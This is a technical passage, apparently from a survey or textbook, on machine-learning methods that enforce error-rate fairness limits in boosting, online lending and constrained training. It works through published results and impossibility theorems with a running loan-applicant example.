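Cruz and Hardt give two reasons why earlier comparisons favored constrained training. Researchers usually adjusted cut-offs until error rates were exactly equal across groups, while the competing methods were allowed some difference, which is easier to achieve. The competing methods also often started from better models. To correct for these differences, Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" each fair model by choosing the cut-off for each group that maximizes the model's accuracy, which shows how good its scores are without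 the constraint.

This result seriously weakens the case for constrained boosting on large tables, where an ordinary boosted model may already predict nearly as well as the data allow. Hardt and colleagues had proved in 2016 that adjusting such a model is close to optimal. Cruz and Hardt's result doesn't extend to photographs or text, which they did not test. Bechavod and Ligett's constructed example also shows that adjustment can fail badly when a model relies on group membership. FairGBM remains useful where law or policy forbids asking applicants about their group, because unlike separate cut-offs, it uses group membership only during training.

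### AdaBoost and AdaFair

AdaBoost, an older kind of boosting, directs each new learner by changing the weights of the training examples, which all start out equal. If a weak learner has a weighted error of e, AdaBoost gives it a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − e)/e) in the final classifier. It then multiplies the weight of each mistake by exp(α) and the weight of each correct answer by exp(−α), and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the first weak learner were the lender's classifier, which has an error of 13.5%, each mistake would end up with 6.4 times the weight of a correct answer, and the 270 mistakes together would carry half the total weight in the next round.

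*AdaFair* (Iosifidis and Ntoutsi, 2019) adds a fairness factor to these weights. In every round, it measures the FPR and FNR gaps, finds the worse-off group for each, and multiplies the weights of that group's mistakes by 1 plus the gap. In the lender's case, the 80 qualified members of Group B whom the classifier rejects would get an extra factor of 1.20, and the 50 unqualified members of Group A whom it accepts would get 1.05. It also gives more weight to mistakes that the weak learner makes with high confidence.

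AdaFair computes the gaps from all the learners so far. When Iosifidis and Ntoutsi used only the latest learner instead, the sum of the two gaps rose by 52 percentage points on the Adult income data and by 45 on a larger set of census records. A single weak learner's error rates swing widely from one round to the next, so the extra weight kept changing and the gaps did not settle.

After training, AdaFair keeps the number of learners that minimizes the gaps plus the average of FPR and FNR. Including the average prevents it from choosing a classifier that has small gaps because it rejects nearly everyone. On the larger census dataset, where only 6% of people were positive, AdaFair and a competing method both reduced the sum of the gaps to about 2 points, but AdaFair's TPRs were above 80% in both groups and the competitor's were below 20%. *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* (Iosifidis,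 Roy and Ntoutsi, 2022) extended AdaFair to equal opportunity and statistical parity and derived a bound on its training error.

### FairProj and its fairness cost

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, argue that changing AdaBoost's weights for fairness generally breaks the proof that makes AdaBoost attractive. The proof uses a weak learner's edge, γ = ½ − e, where e is its weighted error and ½ is the error of a coin toss. Each round multiplies the exponential loss, an upper bound on the number of training errors, by √(1 − 4γ²), which is at most exp(−2γ²). With an edge of 0.1 in each of 100 rounds, the bound on the training error falls to exp(−2), or 13.5%.

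Their method, FairProj, preserves this calculation by keeping two sets of weights. AdaBoost's own weights, q, determine how large a vote each learner gets. A balanced set, w, determines what the learner trains on. For equal opportunity, "balanced" means that the qualified members of the two groups carry nearly equal shares of the total weight, within a tolerance. A round goes as follows:

1. FairProj computes q from the learners so far, as AdaBoost would.
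2. It finds the balanced weights w that are closest to q. This is the "projection".
3. It trains a weak learner on w.
4. It measures the learner's error using q. If the error is at least 50%, training stops.
5. Otherwise, it sets the learner's vote from that error and adds the learner to the model.

Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(w‖q) = Σᵢ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when the two sets of weights are identical. To find the closest balanced weights, FairProj multiplies the weights of one group's qualified members by exp(−λ) and those of the other's by exp(λ), leaves the other weights unchanged, and then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. Here λ is again a multiplier, and is zero when q already meets the tolerance.

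At the start of training, the lender's 500 qualified applicants in Group A carry 25% of the total weight and the 200 in Group B carry 10%. With a tolerance of 0.10, the projection changes these shares to 21.9% and 11.9%. Each qualified applicant's weight falls by about 12% in Group A and rises by 19% in Group B.

The price of this change is that a learner trained on w may do worse on q. To bound the loss, let mᵢ be +1 if the learner labels person i correctly and −1 if it doesn't. The edge under any weights p is then ½ Σᵢ pᵢmᵢ, so the two edges differ by

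½ |Σᵢ (wᵢ − qᵢ) mᵢ| ≤ ½ Σᵢ |wᵢ − qᵢ| ≤ √(KL(w‖q)/2).

The first inequality holds because each mᵢ has size 1, so the difference is greatest when every change in weight counts in the same direction. The middle quantity is the total variation distance between the two sets of weights. The last step uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds this distance in terms of the KL divergence. Asiaee and Aryan call the square root the fairness cost, δ. A learner with edge γ on the balanced weights has an edge of at least γ − δ on AdaBoost's weights.

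In the lender's first round, the KL divergence is 0.0038 and the fairness cost is 0.044. A tree with a 40% error on the balanced weights has an edge of 0.10 on those weights, so it must have an edge of at least 0.056 on AdaBoost's weights. With a tolerance of zero, the fairness cost would be 0.131, and the bound would not rule out the same tree being worse than guessing on AdaBoost's weights.

If γ exceeds δ in every round, substituting γ − δ into AdaBoost's proof gives the convergence theorem:

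training error ≤ exp(−2 Σₜ (γₜ − δₜ)²),

where t numbers the rounds. Tighter tolerances move w further from q, which raises δ and slows the guaranteed progress.

### What happened on the Adult data

Asiaee and Aryan ran FairProj for up to 100 rounds, using decision trees that ask only one question, and averaged the results over ten random splits. These are the results for the equal-opportunity version on the Adult data:

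| Tolerance | Average fairness cost | Rounds before stopping | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.000 | 100 | 85.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.325 | 10 | 81.1% |
| 0.15 | 0.477 | 7.4 | 80.0% |

With a tolerance of 0.40, the weights always met the limit and FairProj behaved exactly like AdaBoost. At tighter tolerances, training stopped early because the trees that did well on the balanced weights soon did no better than guessing on AdaBoost's weights. The TPR gap between men and women fell from 18.5 points with AdaBoost to 4.3 with FairProj at a tolerance of 0.25. Reweighting the data before training left a gap of 11.5 points, with almost no loss of accuracy. Exponentiated gradient reached smaller gaps than FairProj but was less accurate.

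It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from balancing the weights, because FairProj's model had about ten trees at a tolerance of 0.25, while the AdaBoost model had 100. Asiaee and Aryan did not include an AdaBoost model stopped after ten rounds, which might also have had a smaller gap and lower accuracy.

The results were weaker on the other datasets. On COMPAS, a tolerance of 0.25 had no effect, and a tolerance of 0.10 reduced the TPR gap only from 18.8 points to 16.9. On the German credit data, the gap fell from 9.7 points to 4.6 at a tolerance of 0.25, but only to 6.3 at the tighter tolerance of 0.10. The standard deviations on the German data were between 4 and 5 points, so the difference between 4.6 and 6.3 may be due to chance.

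FairProj's tolerance limits the difference in training weight between groups, not the gap in their error rates, and Asiaee and Aryan state that this doesn't guarantee anything about the classifier's predictions. Balancing the weight can work against the group that needs help. If one group had more qualified members and the model also rejected those members more often, AdaBoost would give their mistakes extra weight, and the projection would take some of it away. FairGBM would add weight to those mistakes, because its multipliers respond to the error rates themselves. An appendix defines a version of FairProj for equalized odds, which also balances the weight on the groups' negative cases, but the reported experiments measure only equal opportunity and demographic parity.

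The convergence theorem did not apply to the run that Asiaee and Aryan examined most closely, with a tolerance of 0.25 on the Adult data. The theorem requires the edge on the balanced weights to exceed the fairness cost, but the edge averaged 0.133 and the cost averaged 0.326. The bound on the edge held in all ten rounds, but it guaranteed only that the average edge on AdaBoost's weights was above −0.193, which is worse than guessing. The actual average was 0.131, only 0.002 lower than on the balanced weights. The exponential loss still fell every round, because FairProj measures each learner on AdaBoost's weights before adding it. At a tolerance of 0.15, the average fairness cost was 0.477, close to the largest possible edge of 0.5, so the theorem would apply only if the one-question trees had weighted errors of about 2% or less.

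## When the limits must hold at every live decision

When a lender trains a classifier while making loans, each training round is a decision about one applicant, so a classifier that violates the limits affects applicants immediately.

### What loan records leave out

The lender's feedback is one-sided, covering only the 450 people in Group A and 160 in Group B whom its classifier accepts. The lender never learns that 100 of the people it rejected in Group A and 80 of those it rejected in Group B would have repaid, and the FNR depends on these counts. Because everyone in the loan records was accepted, the rates computed from those records alone are 0% for the FNR and 100% for the FPR in both groups.

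*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a TPR gap measured only on accepted people is always zero, whatever the true gap. The paper also simulates a lender whose customers' credit scores rise after a repayment and fall after a default. Three methods that tried to keep the TPR gap within 5 points using only accepted people had true gaps of 30, 37 and 41 points, while a method that ignored fairness had a gap of 38.

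Predicting the missing outcomes can also hide a gap if the predictions are wrong. Suppose the lender estimates that 30 of the 840 people it rejected in Group B would have repaid, when the true number is 80. Group B's TPR then appears to be 120 out of 150, or 80%, which matches Group A's. Its true TPR is 120 out of 200, or 60%, so the error hides a 20-point gap.

### Accepting everyone first

Bechavod and colleagues require the limit to hold in every round, measured on the whole population of applicants. Their algorithm may break it only with a small probability δ over the entire run. At the start, the learner doesn't know the error rates of any useful classifier, but it does know those of a constant predictor. Accepting everybody gives an FPR of 100% and an FNR of 0% in each group, so it meets any gap tolerance, and it also reveals every applicant's true outcome.

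For a run of T decisions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It accepts everyone for roughly √T rounds and records who repays.
2. It uses these records to define a set of permitted randomized classifiers, each a mixture of at most two classifiers with an FPR gap, on the recorded data, no larger than the tolerance γ plus a small allowance.
3. For the rest of the run, it chooses only from this set and gradually favors the members that make fewer mistakes. The reductions algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues serves as a subroutine for finding good members.

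Mixtures of two are enough because only one gap needs limiting, just as the lender's best mixture in the earlier example needed only U and W.

The third step still has to handle one-sided feedback. The algorithm assigns a penalty of 0 to a repaid loan, 2 to a default and 1 to any rejection, so it doesn't need to know whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Compared with counting mistakes, this adds 1 for each applicant who would default, whether or not that applicant gets a loan. The addition is the same for every classifier, so it doesn't change which one is best. The algorithm also keeps a small minimum probability of accepting and of rejecting each applicant. If it accepts some kind of applicant only 10% of the time, each of those loans counts ten times in its estimates. These random decisions mix the two constant predictors, so they don't create a gap either.

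Bechavod and colleagues measure regret, here the number of extra mistakes compared with always using the best randomized classifier within the tolerance γ. They prove that regret grows roughly as √T, while the gap in every round stays within γ plus an extra tolerance of about T^(−1/4). The extra tolerance is essentially the sampling error of a rate measured on the n people accepted in the first phase. That error is about 1/√n, and n is about √T.

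With a million applicants, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the lender would accept everyone for about 1,000 rounds. It would make about 1,000 extra mistakes in total and need an extra tolerance of about 0.03, or 3 percentage points. Because 65% of applicants in the lender's population would default, about 650 of the first 1,000 loans would default, even though the extra mistakes and tolerance seem small for a run of this size.

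The ignored factors are large. With 1,000 candidate classifiers and a 0.1% chance of ever breaking the limit, the logarithm alone raises the extra tolerance to about 12 points. One error term in the proof is still about 48 in the millionth round, although an error rate can't exceed 1. The theorem shows how its bounds grow with T, but it doesn't predict a lender's actual results.

Bechavod and colleagues also prove the result only for a limit on FPR. They explain that the same argument works for FNR, but they don't limit the two together. The accept-everyone phase would satisfy full equalized odds, but the proof for the later phase would need new work because the best mixture may need three classifiers when there are two gaps to limit. The proof also assumes that applicants come from a fixed population and that the learner may use group membership when it decides.

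### Why the learner cannot explore less

To reduce the extra tolerance to β, the lender must accept everyone for about 1/β² rounds, which is 10,000 rounds for 1 point and about 100,000 for a third of a point. At 1 point, a much simpler plan does equally well, up to constants and logarithms. The lender accepts 10,000 people, picks the best classifier that passes the limit and never changes it. The more elaborate learning phase therefore helps only a lender willing to allow a looser tolerance in exchange for fewer bad loans.

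Bechavod and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Their proof uses two nearly identical populations and four classifiers, including the two constant predictors. For a tolerance of 1 point, classifier F has an error of 25% and an FPR gap of 4 points in one population, while classifier G has an error of 23% and no gap. In the other population, these values are swapped.

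A learner that doesn't know which population it faces must limit both F and G to about a quarter of its decisions each, because using whichever one is unfair more often than that would push the gap above 1 point. It must make the remaining half of its decisions with a constant predictor, which is wrong 50% of the time. This continues until the learner has enough data to tell the two populations apart. Because they differ so little, that takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/(tolerance)². The constants are loose here as well. At a tolerance of 1 point, the proof as written covers less than one round, so it too shows only how the number of rounds grows as the tolerance shrinks and doesn't give a usable number.

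### Cheaper exploration and repeated retraining

Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, object that a bank would be unlikely to accept huge losses at the start to gather information. Their method instead explores a little in every batch of applicants. It uses a trained classifier for the kinds of applicants with enough observed outcomes and grants a limited number of loans at random among the rest.

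A cap on the false discovery rate, the share of accepted applicants who default, limits how many exploratory loans the lender can make. Suppose the cap is 15% and the classifier keeps the rate to 7.5% among familiar kinds of applicant. For every 1,000 loans to these applicants, the lender can add 88 exploratory ones. Even if all 88 default, there are 163 defaults among 1,088 loans, which is just under 15%.

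Keswani and colleagues tested this on income data for about 251,000 Californians, split into 40 batches. They counted a gain of 200 for each correct acceptance and a loss of 500 for each wrong one. With fairness measures in both parts of the method, revenue averaged 74,100 per batch, close to the 75,700 of an ideal classifier trained on everyone's outcomes. The TPR gap between Black and white people averaged 6 points, compared with 11 for a classifier retrained each time without exploration. The standard errors were 4 and 8 points, so the improvement is uncertain. They did not test the accept-everyone method.

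Keswani and colleagues guarantee a limit on bad loans in each batch if the batches are large enough, but they don't guarantee a limit on the gap in error rates. In the experiment, their fairness constraint applied to selection rates, and only for familiar kinds of applicant. Accepting everyone costs more, but it keeps the error rates equal from the first decision.

Randomizing loan decisions can cause problems that revenue doesn't measure. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that two people with the same record may get different answers, which could breach anti-discrimination law in some places and seem unfair to customers. The benefit can also come too late. In an earlier experiment they cite, random strategies did not overtake a fixed rule until the 50th time step.

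Lee and colleagues suggest aiming exploration at applicants the model is unsure about. For example, with a decision cut-off of 50%, an applicant with an estimated repayment chance of 45%, give or take 10 points, would be eligible for an exploratory loan, but one at 45%, give or take 3 points, would not. Groups with little past data tend to have wider margins of error, so they get more of these loans without any rule that favors them. In simulations with a model updated every quarter, this exploration could improve fairness measures without reducing the lender's utility. However, Lee and colleagues set no limit on error rates, so their method did not control the size of the remaining gap between groups.

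Valdrighi and colleagues' method, SELLF, enforces a limit while retraining repeatedly. It predicts the missing outcomes and splits the tolerance in half. One half limits the gap computed with the predictions, and the other limits how far prediction errors could distort that gap. The distortion is hard to bound when rejected applicants look very different from everyone the lender has accepted, so SELLF adds a penalty that pushes it to accept more applicants like those it rejects.

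In the simulated lending task, SELLF's true TPR gap was 3 points. Its balance grew from 1,000 to 1,246, while the method that ignored fairness reached about 1,625, so SELLF's gain was about 60% smaller. The limit itself accounts for part of that shortfall, since a comparison method that could see everyone's true outcomes had a gap of 5 points and a balance of only 1,157. These figures describe the policy after 500,000 training steps. Nothing kept the gap within 5 points during those steps, and Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that in highly consequential settings it may not be feasible to deploy a policy just to let it learn.

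### When the order of arrivals causes the gap

All of these guarantees assume some regularity in who applies. Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018), in *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*, study the case where outcomes can follow any pattern over time, including one chosen by an adversary who knows the learning algorithm. They keep the rest of the problem easy by showing the learner the true outcome after every decision and giving it only a few predictors to combine, each of which already satisfies equalized odds. If applicants came from a fixed population, the learner could quickly find the best predictor and use it from then on.

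The construction has two predictors. One rejects everyone. The other, the screener, is wrong slightly more than 25% of the time, whatever the person's group or true outcome. Suppose 8,000 people apply, half from Group A and half from Group B, and the learner ignores group membership. In the first half of the run, half of Group A is qualified and nobody in Group B is. In the second half, half of Group A is still qualified, but now everyone in Group B is too.

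| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants, first half | 1,000 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 |
| Qualified applicants, second half | 1,000 of 2,000 | 2,000 of 2,000 |
| Qualified people rejected, first half | 1,000 | 0 |
| Qualified people rejected, second half | 250 | 500 |
| FNR over the whole run | 62.5% | 25% |

In the first half, rejecting everybody is wrong 25% of the time, slightly less often than the screener. A learner guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best predictor must therefore reject almost everyone. In the second half, rejecting everybody is wrong 75% of the time, so the learner has to switch to the screener. All of Group B's qualified people arrive after the switch, while half of Group A's arrive before it. Over the whole run, each group has 4,000 applicants and 2,000 qualified people, so the cause isn't visible in the final totals. *On preserving non-discrimination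 when combining expert advice* proves that the gap can be arbitrarily close to 37.5 points for any learner that has this guarantee and ignores group membership.

The learner could have avoided the gap by using the screener from the start, but it has no advance information about the second half. If nobody had been qualified in the second half, rejecting everybody would have been the best choice throughout, and each early use of the screener would have added slightly to the learner's regret. The increase per decision is tiny, so in this example a lender who tolerated a slightly higher error rate could keep the FNRs equal, but could not also guarantee that average regret would shrink to zero.

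The problem remains even if the learner can use group membership. In a second construction, the only predictors are "accept everybody" and "reject everybody", and Group A is the smaller group. For a short opening phase, the adversary makes a member of Group A qualified only when the learner's probability of rejecting that person is about 99%, so Group A's FNR is about 99%. Afterwards, everyone in Group B is qualified and nobody in Group A is, and the learner has to accept enough of Group B to meet its guarantee. If Group A is 20% of applicants, the FNR gap between the groups can exceed 36 points.

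This second result is mathematically stronger but less informative for a lender. In a run of a million applicants, the construction guarantees only about 20 qualified people in Group A, and real applicants don't become creditworthy in response to a lender's private probabilities. The first construction is more worrying because a single change in the economy could produce a similar pattern.

### Why equal overall error rates escape

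Blum and colleagues found that a learner can meet a weaker goal even when an adversary chooses the order. If each predictor has the same overall error rate in both groups, the learner can keep the groups' overall error rates nearly equal and still do nearly as well as the best predictor. For each group, it runs a separate copy of multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm that gives each predictor a weight and shrinks that weight whenever the predictor is wrong.

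The proof depends on the fact that, in the long run, multiplicative weights does no better or worse than the best single predictor. To see how this works with the 8,000 applicants, suppose as an approximation that the learner follows whichever predictor has made fewer mistakes so far in the applicant's group. In Group A that is soon the screener, which makes about 1,000 mistakes on 4,000 people. In Group B the learner rejects everyone in the first half and makes no mistakes, while the screener would have made 500. In the second half, the learner wrongly rejects about 667 people before that lead of 500 is used up. It then switches to the screener and makes about 333 more mistakes. The total is again 1,000, so both groups have an error rate of 25%.

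A learner that adapted faster would make the groups' error rates unequal. If it switched to the screener as soon as the second half began, it would make only 500 mistakes in Group B, and the groups' error rates would be 25% and 12.5%. Blum and colleagues prove that algorithms designed to keep up with a changing best predictor can't guarantee equal overall error rates, though such algorithms are normally considered better.

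Equal overall error rates are also a poor substitute for equalized odds. In the example, Group A has an FPR and an FNR of 25%, while Group B has an FPR of 0% and an FNR of 50%. Blum and colleagues give a worse case, in which a racist admissions officer admits every student from one group and none from the other. If half of each group is qualified, the error rate is 50% for both. They recommend equal error rates only where all mistakes are similarly harmful, as in speech recognition.

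### G-FORCE

In *Towards Reducing Biases in Combining Multiple Experts Online*, Sun, Ramírez Díaz and colleagues (2021) return to equalized odds, replacing the adversary with applicants who arrive at random from a population. They also assume that the learner sees every true outcome, including those of rejected people. Their algorithm, G-FORCE, runs a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each combination of group and true outcome, so two groups need four copies. Each copy learns which predictor works best for its combination, such as the qualified members of Group B.

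The learner doesn't know the true outcome when it has to decide, so G-FORCE picks one of the group's two copies at random. That copy picks a predictor, and once the outcome is known, G-FORCE updates only the copy that matches that outcome. Using the wrong copy tends to cause extra mistakes, and G-FORCE estimates how many. It then sets the probability of picking each copy so that these extra mistakes raise the error rates of both groups by about the same amount.

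Sun and colleagues bound the FPR gap by a sum of three terms:

- (1 + η − c) times the FPR of the best predictor, where η is the learning rate and c = ln(1 − η)/ln(1 − η(1 + η));
- (1 + η) times the largest gap of any single predictor;
- the difference between the groups in the extra FPR caused by using the wrong copy.

A matching bound covers the FNR gap. At the learning rate of 0.35 used in the experiments, the factor in the first term is about 0.68. If the best predictor has an FPR of 10%, the FPR bound allows a gap of 6.8 percentage points even when every predictor treats the groups identically and the third term is zero. The algorithm can't always make the third term zero, because the equations for the probabilities may have no exact solution, in which case it uses the closest approximation. The bound on total mistakes also includes all the extra mistakes from using wrong copies, which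 can grow in proportion to the number of decisions.

The experiments used five standard classifiers, trained on 70% of each dataset, as the predictors. The people in the other 30% arrived one at a time. The table compares G-FORCE with Blum and colleagues' method of running one copy per group.

| Dataset | FPR gap, one copy per group → G-FORCE | FNR gap, one copy per group → G-FORCE |
|---|---|---|
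| Adult income | 5 → 4 points | 17 → 8 points |
| COMPAS | 20 → 18 points | 27 → 25 points |
| German credit | 40 → 32 points | 21 → 18 points |

The average regret was at most 0.01 per decision for both methods. Only the FNR result on the Adult data is a clear improvement. On COMPAS the differences are smaller than the standard deviations of 3 to 4 points, and on the German data the FPR gaps varied by 13 to 15 points between runs. A gap of 25 points is also far from equalized odds. Part of the reason is that G-FORCE can only choose between the predictors, not change them.

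Sun and colleagues leave open what to do when outcomes arrive late, as they do with loans. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, allow for such delays. Their learner also chooses among fixed classifiers, which can include language models and human experts. For each one, it keeps a probability distribution over its accuracy and its rates in each group. In every round, the learner draws one value from each distribution, scores each classifier as accuracy minus λ times the gap minus any fee for using it, and picks the classifier with the highest score. For equalized odds, the learner can update the rates only after the true outcome arrives.

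The user chooses this λ, and it stays fixed instead of rising while a limit is broken, so the method can settle on a classifier with a large gap if it is accurate enough. Part of the theoretical bound on regret is proportional to λ² divided by the smallest group's share of the population, so that part grows tenfold if the share falls from 50% to 5%. For error rates, the number of qualified or unqualified people in the group also matters.

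### A limit in every round or on average

The results of Bechavod and colleagues and Blum and colleagues do not conflict, because they concern different requirements. Bechavod and colleagues require the classifier used in each round to meet the limit, and they assume that applicants come from a fixed population. Blum and colleagues apply the limit to error rates over the whole history and let the pattern of outcomes change. Their limit is more lenient toward any single decision, but it is unattainable because cases arrive in an unpredictable order.

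A classifier can meet a limit on the average gap in error rates even if the gap exceeds that limit in every round. Suppose a lender's false negative rate is 20 percentage points higher for Group B during the first half of a run and 20 points higher for Group A during the second. If each group has the same number of qualified applicants in both halves, the average gap is zero. But favoring Group B in the second half doesn't compensate the Group B applicants who were wrongly denied loans in the first.

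Average limits are easier to meet, though, and the multipliers from batch training carry over to them. In *Online Decision Making with Fairness over Time*, Chen, Günlük and colleagues update each multiplier after every decision. The multiplier rises when past decisions have pushed the running total beyond the limit, which steers the next decision in the other direction. They prove that the total violation over T decisions grows only as √T. Over a million decisions, that averages about 0.001 per decision, ignoring constants, compared with the extra tolerance of 0.03 for a limit in every round. This bound always holds, but their guarantee of near-optimal reward assumes that cases arrive in random order. In their examples, which involve sharing out work or exposure, the decision-maker sees the effect of each choice at once, whereas a lender trying to equalize FNRs would still lack the outcomes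 of everyone it rejected.

Chen and colleagues also warn that a platform which pursues immediate rewards can build up a "fairness debt" that later becomes difficult or impossible to undo. In the example with 8,000 applicants, the learner has rejected 1,000 of Group A's total of 2,000 qualified applicants by the end of the first half. Even if it accepts all the others, Group A's final FNR will be 50%. The learner can then equalize the final rates only by rejecting at least 1,000 qualified members of Group B.

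## Which limits can be met, and when training collapses

Raising penalties each round helps only if some useful classifier meets the limits. Tight ceilings can be impossible for any classifier to meet. At least one classifier can always meet tight gap tolerances, but it may be a constant predictor, which gives everyone the same label. A trainer can often tell in advance which limits will cause trouble by working out which error rates are possible in each group.

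### The attainable region

On the ROC plot, the lender's classifier has an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 80% for Group A, and 5% and 60% for Group B. The lender can move either point without any new information. Rejecting some of the accepted applicants at random moves it straight toward (0, 0), where the lender rejects everyone. Accepting some of the rejected applicants at random moves it straight toward (1, 1). Reversing every label reflects it through the center of the plot. Hardt and colleagues prove that the rates the lender can reach for each group fill a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), the classifier's own point and the reversed classifier's point.

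Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same FPR and TPR, so that point has to lie in both regions. For the lender, the common point with the fewest errors has an FPR of 7.6% and a TPR of 61.1%. To reach it, the lender randomly rejects about 24% of the Group A applicants its classifier accepts and randomly accepts about 3% of the Group B applicants it rejects.

If the lender has scores as well as labels, it can also change the cut-offs, and each region grows to fill the space between the group's ROC curve and the diagonal. At an FPR of 7.6%, both groups can then have a TPR of 64.6%, the value on Group B's curve. Training may enlarge the common region further. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, prove that a learner with all the features can reach every point that adjusting a finished classifier can, and possibly more. Training has no such advantage when the scores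 already contain all the information about repayment in the data. This is consistent with Cruz and Hardt's finding that separate cut-offs matched constrained training on large census tables.

All this assumes that decisions are allowed to depend on group membership. If they aren't, the lender can't move one group's point independently of the other's, and a point that lies in both regions may still be unachievable.

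### Guessing passes every gap tolerance

Every group's region contains the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where FPR equals TPR. A predictor that ignores its input and accepts each applicant with probability c gives (c, c) in every group, so all the gaps are zero. This is why it was safe to accept everyone at the start of live lending, and also why no gap tolerance, however small, can rule out these useless predictors.

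Some other criteria have even stranger trivial solutions. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) studies "sufficiency", which requires people with the same label to have the same chance of a positive outcome in every group. If everyone in a group can be given the same label, sufficiency can always be met by accepting everyone in the group with the higher base rate and rejecting everyone in the other. No label then occurs in both groups, so there is nothing to compare. The lender would give loans to all of Group A and none of Group B, which equalized odds forbids.

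Imposing several criteria at once can make a classifier's decisions closer to random guessing. Under exact equalized odds, the difference between the two groups' selection rates equals the 30-point difference between their base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. If the lender also wants selection rates within 5 points of each other, TPR can exceed FPR by at most 17 points. With the current classifier, TPR exceeds FPR by 70 points in Group A and 55 in Group B.

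### Ceilings that exclude guessing

Limits on the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) can rule out guessing. Let a be the limit on FPR and b the limit on FNR in every group. A predictor that ignores its input and accepts each applicant with probability c has an FPR of c and an FNR of 1 − c. It meets both limits when 1 − b ≤ c ≤ a, and no such c exists if a + b < 1.

- If a + b is at least 1, then 1 − b is no larger than a, and any c between them works.
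- If a + b is below 1, then 1 − b is larger than a, and no c works.

So the two ceilings exclude every input-blind predictor exactly when a + b is below 1. Pleiss and colleagues draw the same boundary on their plot of FNR against FPR, where trivial classifiers lie on a diagonal and any classifier above it is worse than random. The argument holds within each group, so the ceilings also exclude predictors that use only group membership.

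Limits on both FPR and FNR are needed to rule out classifiers that ignore applicants' data. If the only limit is 5% on FPR, the lender can meet it by rejecting everyone. Limits of 60% on FPR and 50% on FNR rule out both accepting everyone and rejecting everyone, but accepting 55% of applicants at random still meets them.

Ceilings that exclude guesses can still be unattainable. They can be met only if the point with FPR a and TPR 1 − b lies on or below every group's ROC curve. The table uses the formulas for the lender's two curves, except for Group A's FNR at an FPR of 10%, which is the classifier's actual 20%.

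| FPR ceiling | Lowest possible FNR, Group A | Lowest possible FNR, Group B | Lowest possible FNR when guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 40% | 95% |
| 10% | 20% | 32% | 90% |
| 20% | 15% | 24% | 80% |
| 30% | 11% | 19% | 70% |

The classifier can meet limits of 10% on FPR and 25% on FNR for Group A but not for Group B, where bringing the FNR down to 25% requires an FPR of about 18%. With the FPR limit raised to 20%, it can meet both limits for both groups.

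Attainable ceilings remain attainable when a gap tolerance is added, provided that the lender may use group membership and randomize. If the point (a, 1 − b) is below every group's curve and above the diagonal, it is in every group's region, so the lender can put all the groups at that point and have no gap.

### What a capped multiplier does when there is no solution

Suppose the lender asks for 10% and 25% anyway and trains with exponentiated gradient. The algorithm doesn't crash or report an error. Because Agarwal and colleagues cap the sum of the multipliers, the game has a solution even when the limits have none. The multiplier player's best reply always puts the whole cap on the worst violation, so the classifier player ends up minimizing

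error + cap × (largest excess over any limit).

The cap now acts as a fixed penalty. In the lender's case, the solution gives Group B an FPR of 13.7% and an FNR of 28.7%, each 3.7 percentage points over its ceiling. Moving Group B's cut-off in either direction would raise one of the two rates.

The fine also distorts the penalties. With a cap of 100, the multipliers settle at about 47 for Group B's FPR and 53 for its FNR. The penalty is then about 533 for rejecting a qualified member of Group B and about 118 for accepting an unqualified one, but still 1 for any mistake in Group A. This does no harm to Group A if the lender's model treats the two groups separately, but a simpler model that shares its parameters between the groups would learn almost entirely from Group B's records.

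A large enough excess over the limits can show that they were impossible to meet. Agarwal and colleagues' bound on the excess, about 1 point with a cap of 100, assumes that some mixture of classifiers meets all the limits. If the algorithm passes its stopping test at that cap with an excess of 3.7 points, no mixture of the available classifiers meets the limits on the training data. With a cap of 5, the bound is too loose to draw any conclusion from an excess of 3.7 points. The inference also requires the learner to find the best classifier in every round, which common learners do only approximately.

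When the ceilings are impossible to meet, methods that don't cap the multipliers, such as the basic scheme that Ramirez and colleagues describe, don't converge. At least one of Group B's multipliers keeps growing, and ordinary accuracy counts for less and less. A multiplier that is still climbing steadily at the end of a long run can therefore suggest that the ceilings are impossible, though a step size that is too small produces the same pattern.

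### When the most accurate fair classifier is a constant

If the only constraints are gap tolerances, training can produce a trivial solution. *On the Impossibility of Non-trivial Accuracy in Presence of Fairness Constraints* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2022) proves that this solution can be the best one available. Accuracy is trivial here if it is no higher than that of the best constant predictor. Whenever there are two groups and the other features have at least two possible values, some distribution of people and outcomes exists under which every classifier with equal opportunity has trivial accuracy. This includes randomized classifiers and classifiers that use group membership.

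They also give a small example, shown here with 800 loan applicants in place of abstract variables.

| Applicants | Number | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, short credit record | 300 | 135 (45%) |
| Younger, long credit record | 100 | 75 (75%) |
| Older, short credit record | 200 | 150 (75%) |
| Older, long credit record | 200 | 160 (80%) |

Without a fairness limit, the most accurate classifier rejects the younger applicants with short records and accepts everyone else. It classifies 550 people correctly, or 68.75%. Its TPR is 100% for older applicants and 36% for younger ones. A classifier that accepts everyone classifies 520 people correctly, or 65%, and has the same TPR for both groups.

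Accepting everyone is 65% accurate, and no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity does better. If the lender instead lowers both groups' TPRs by 10 points, the most accurate way to do so among younger applicants is to reject 21 who would repay and about 26 who would default, all with short records. This gains about 5 correct decisions. Among older applicants, the lender has to reject 31 who would repay and only about 10 who would default, which loses about 21. The net loss is about 16, and lowering the TPRs further increases it. Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity, so accepting everyone is also the most accurate classifier under equalized odds.

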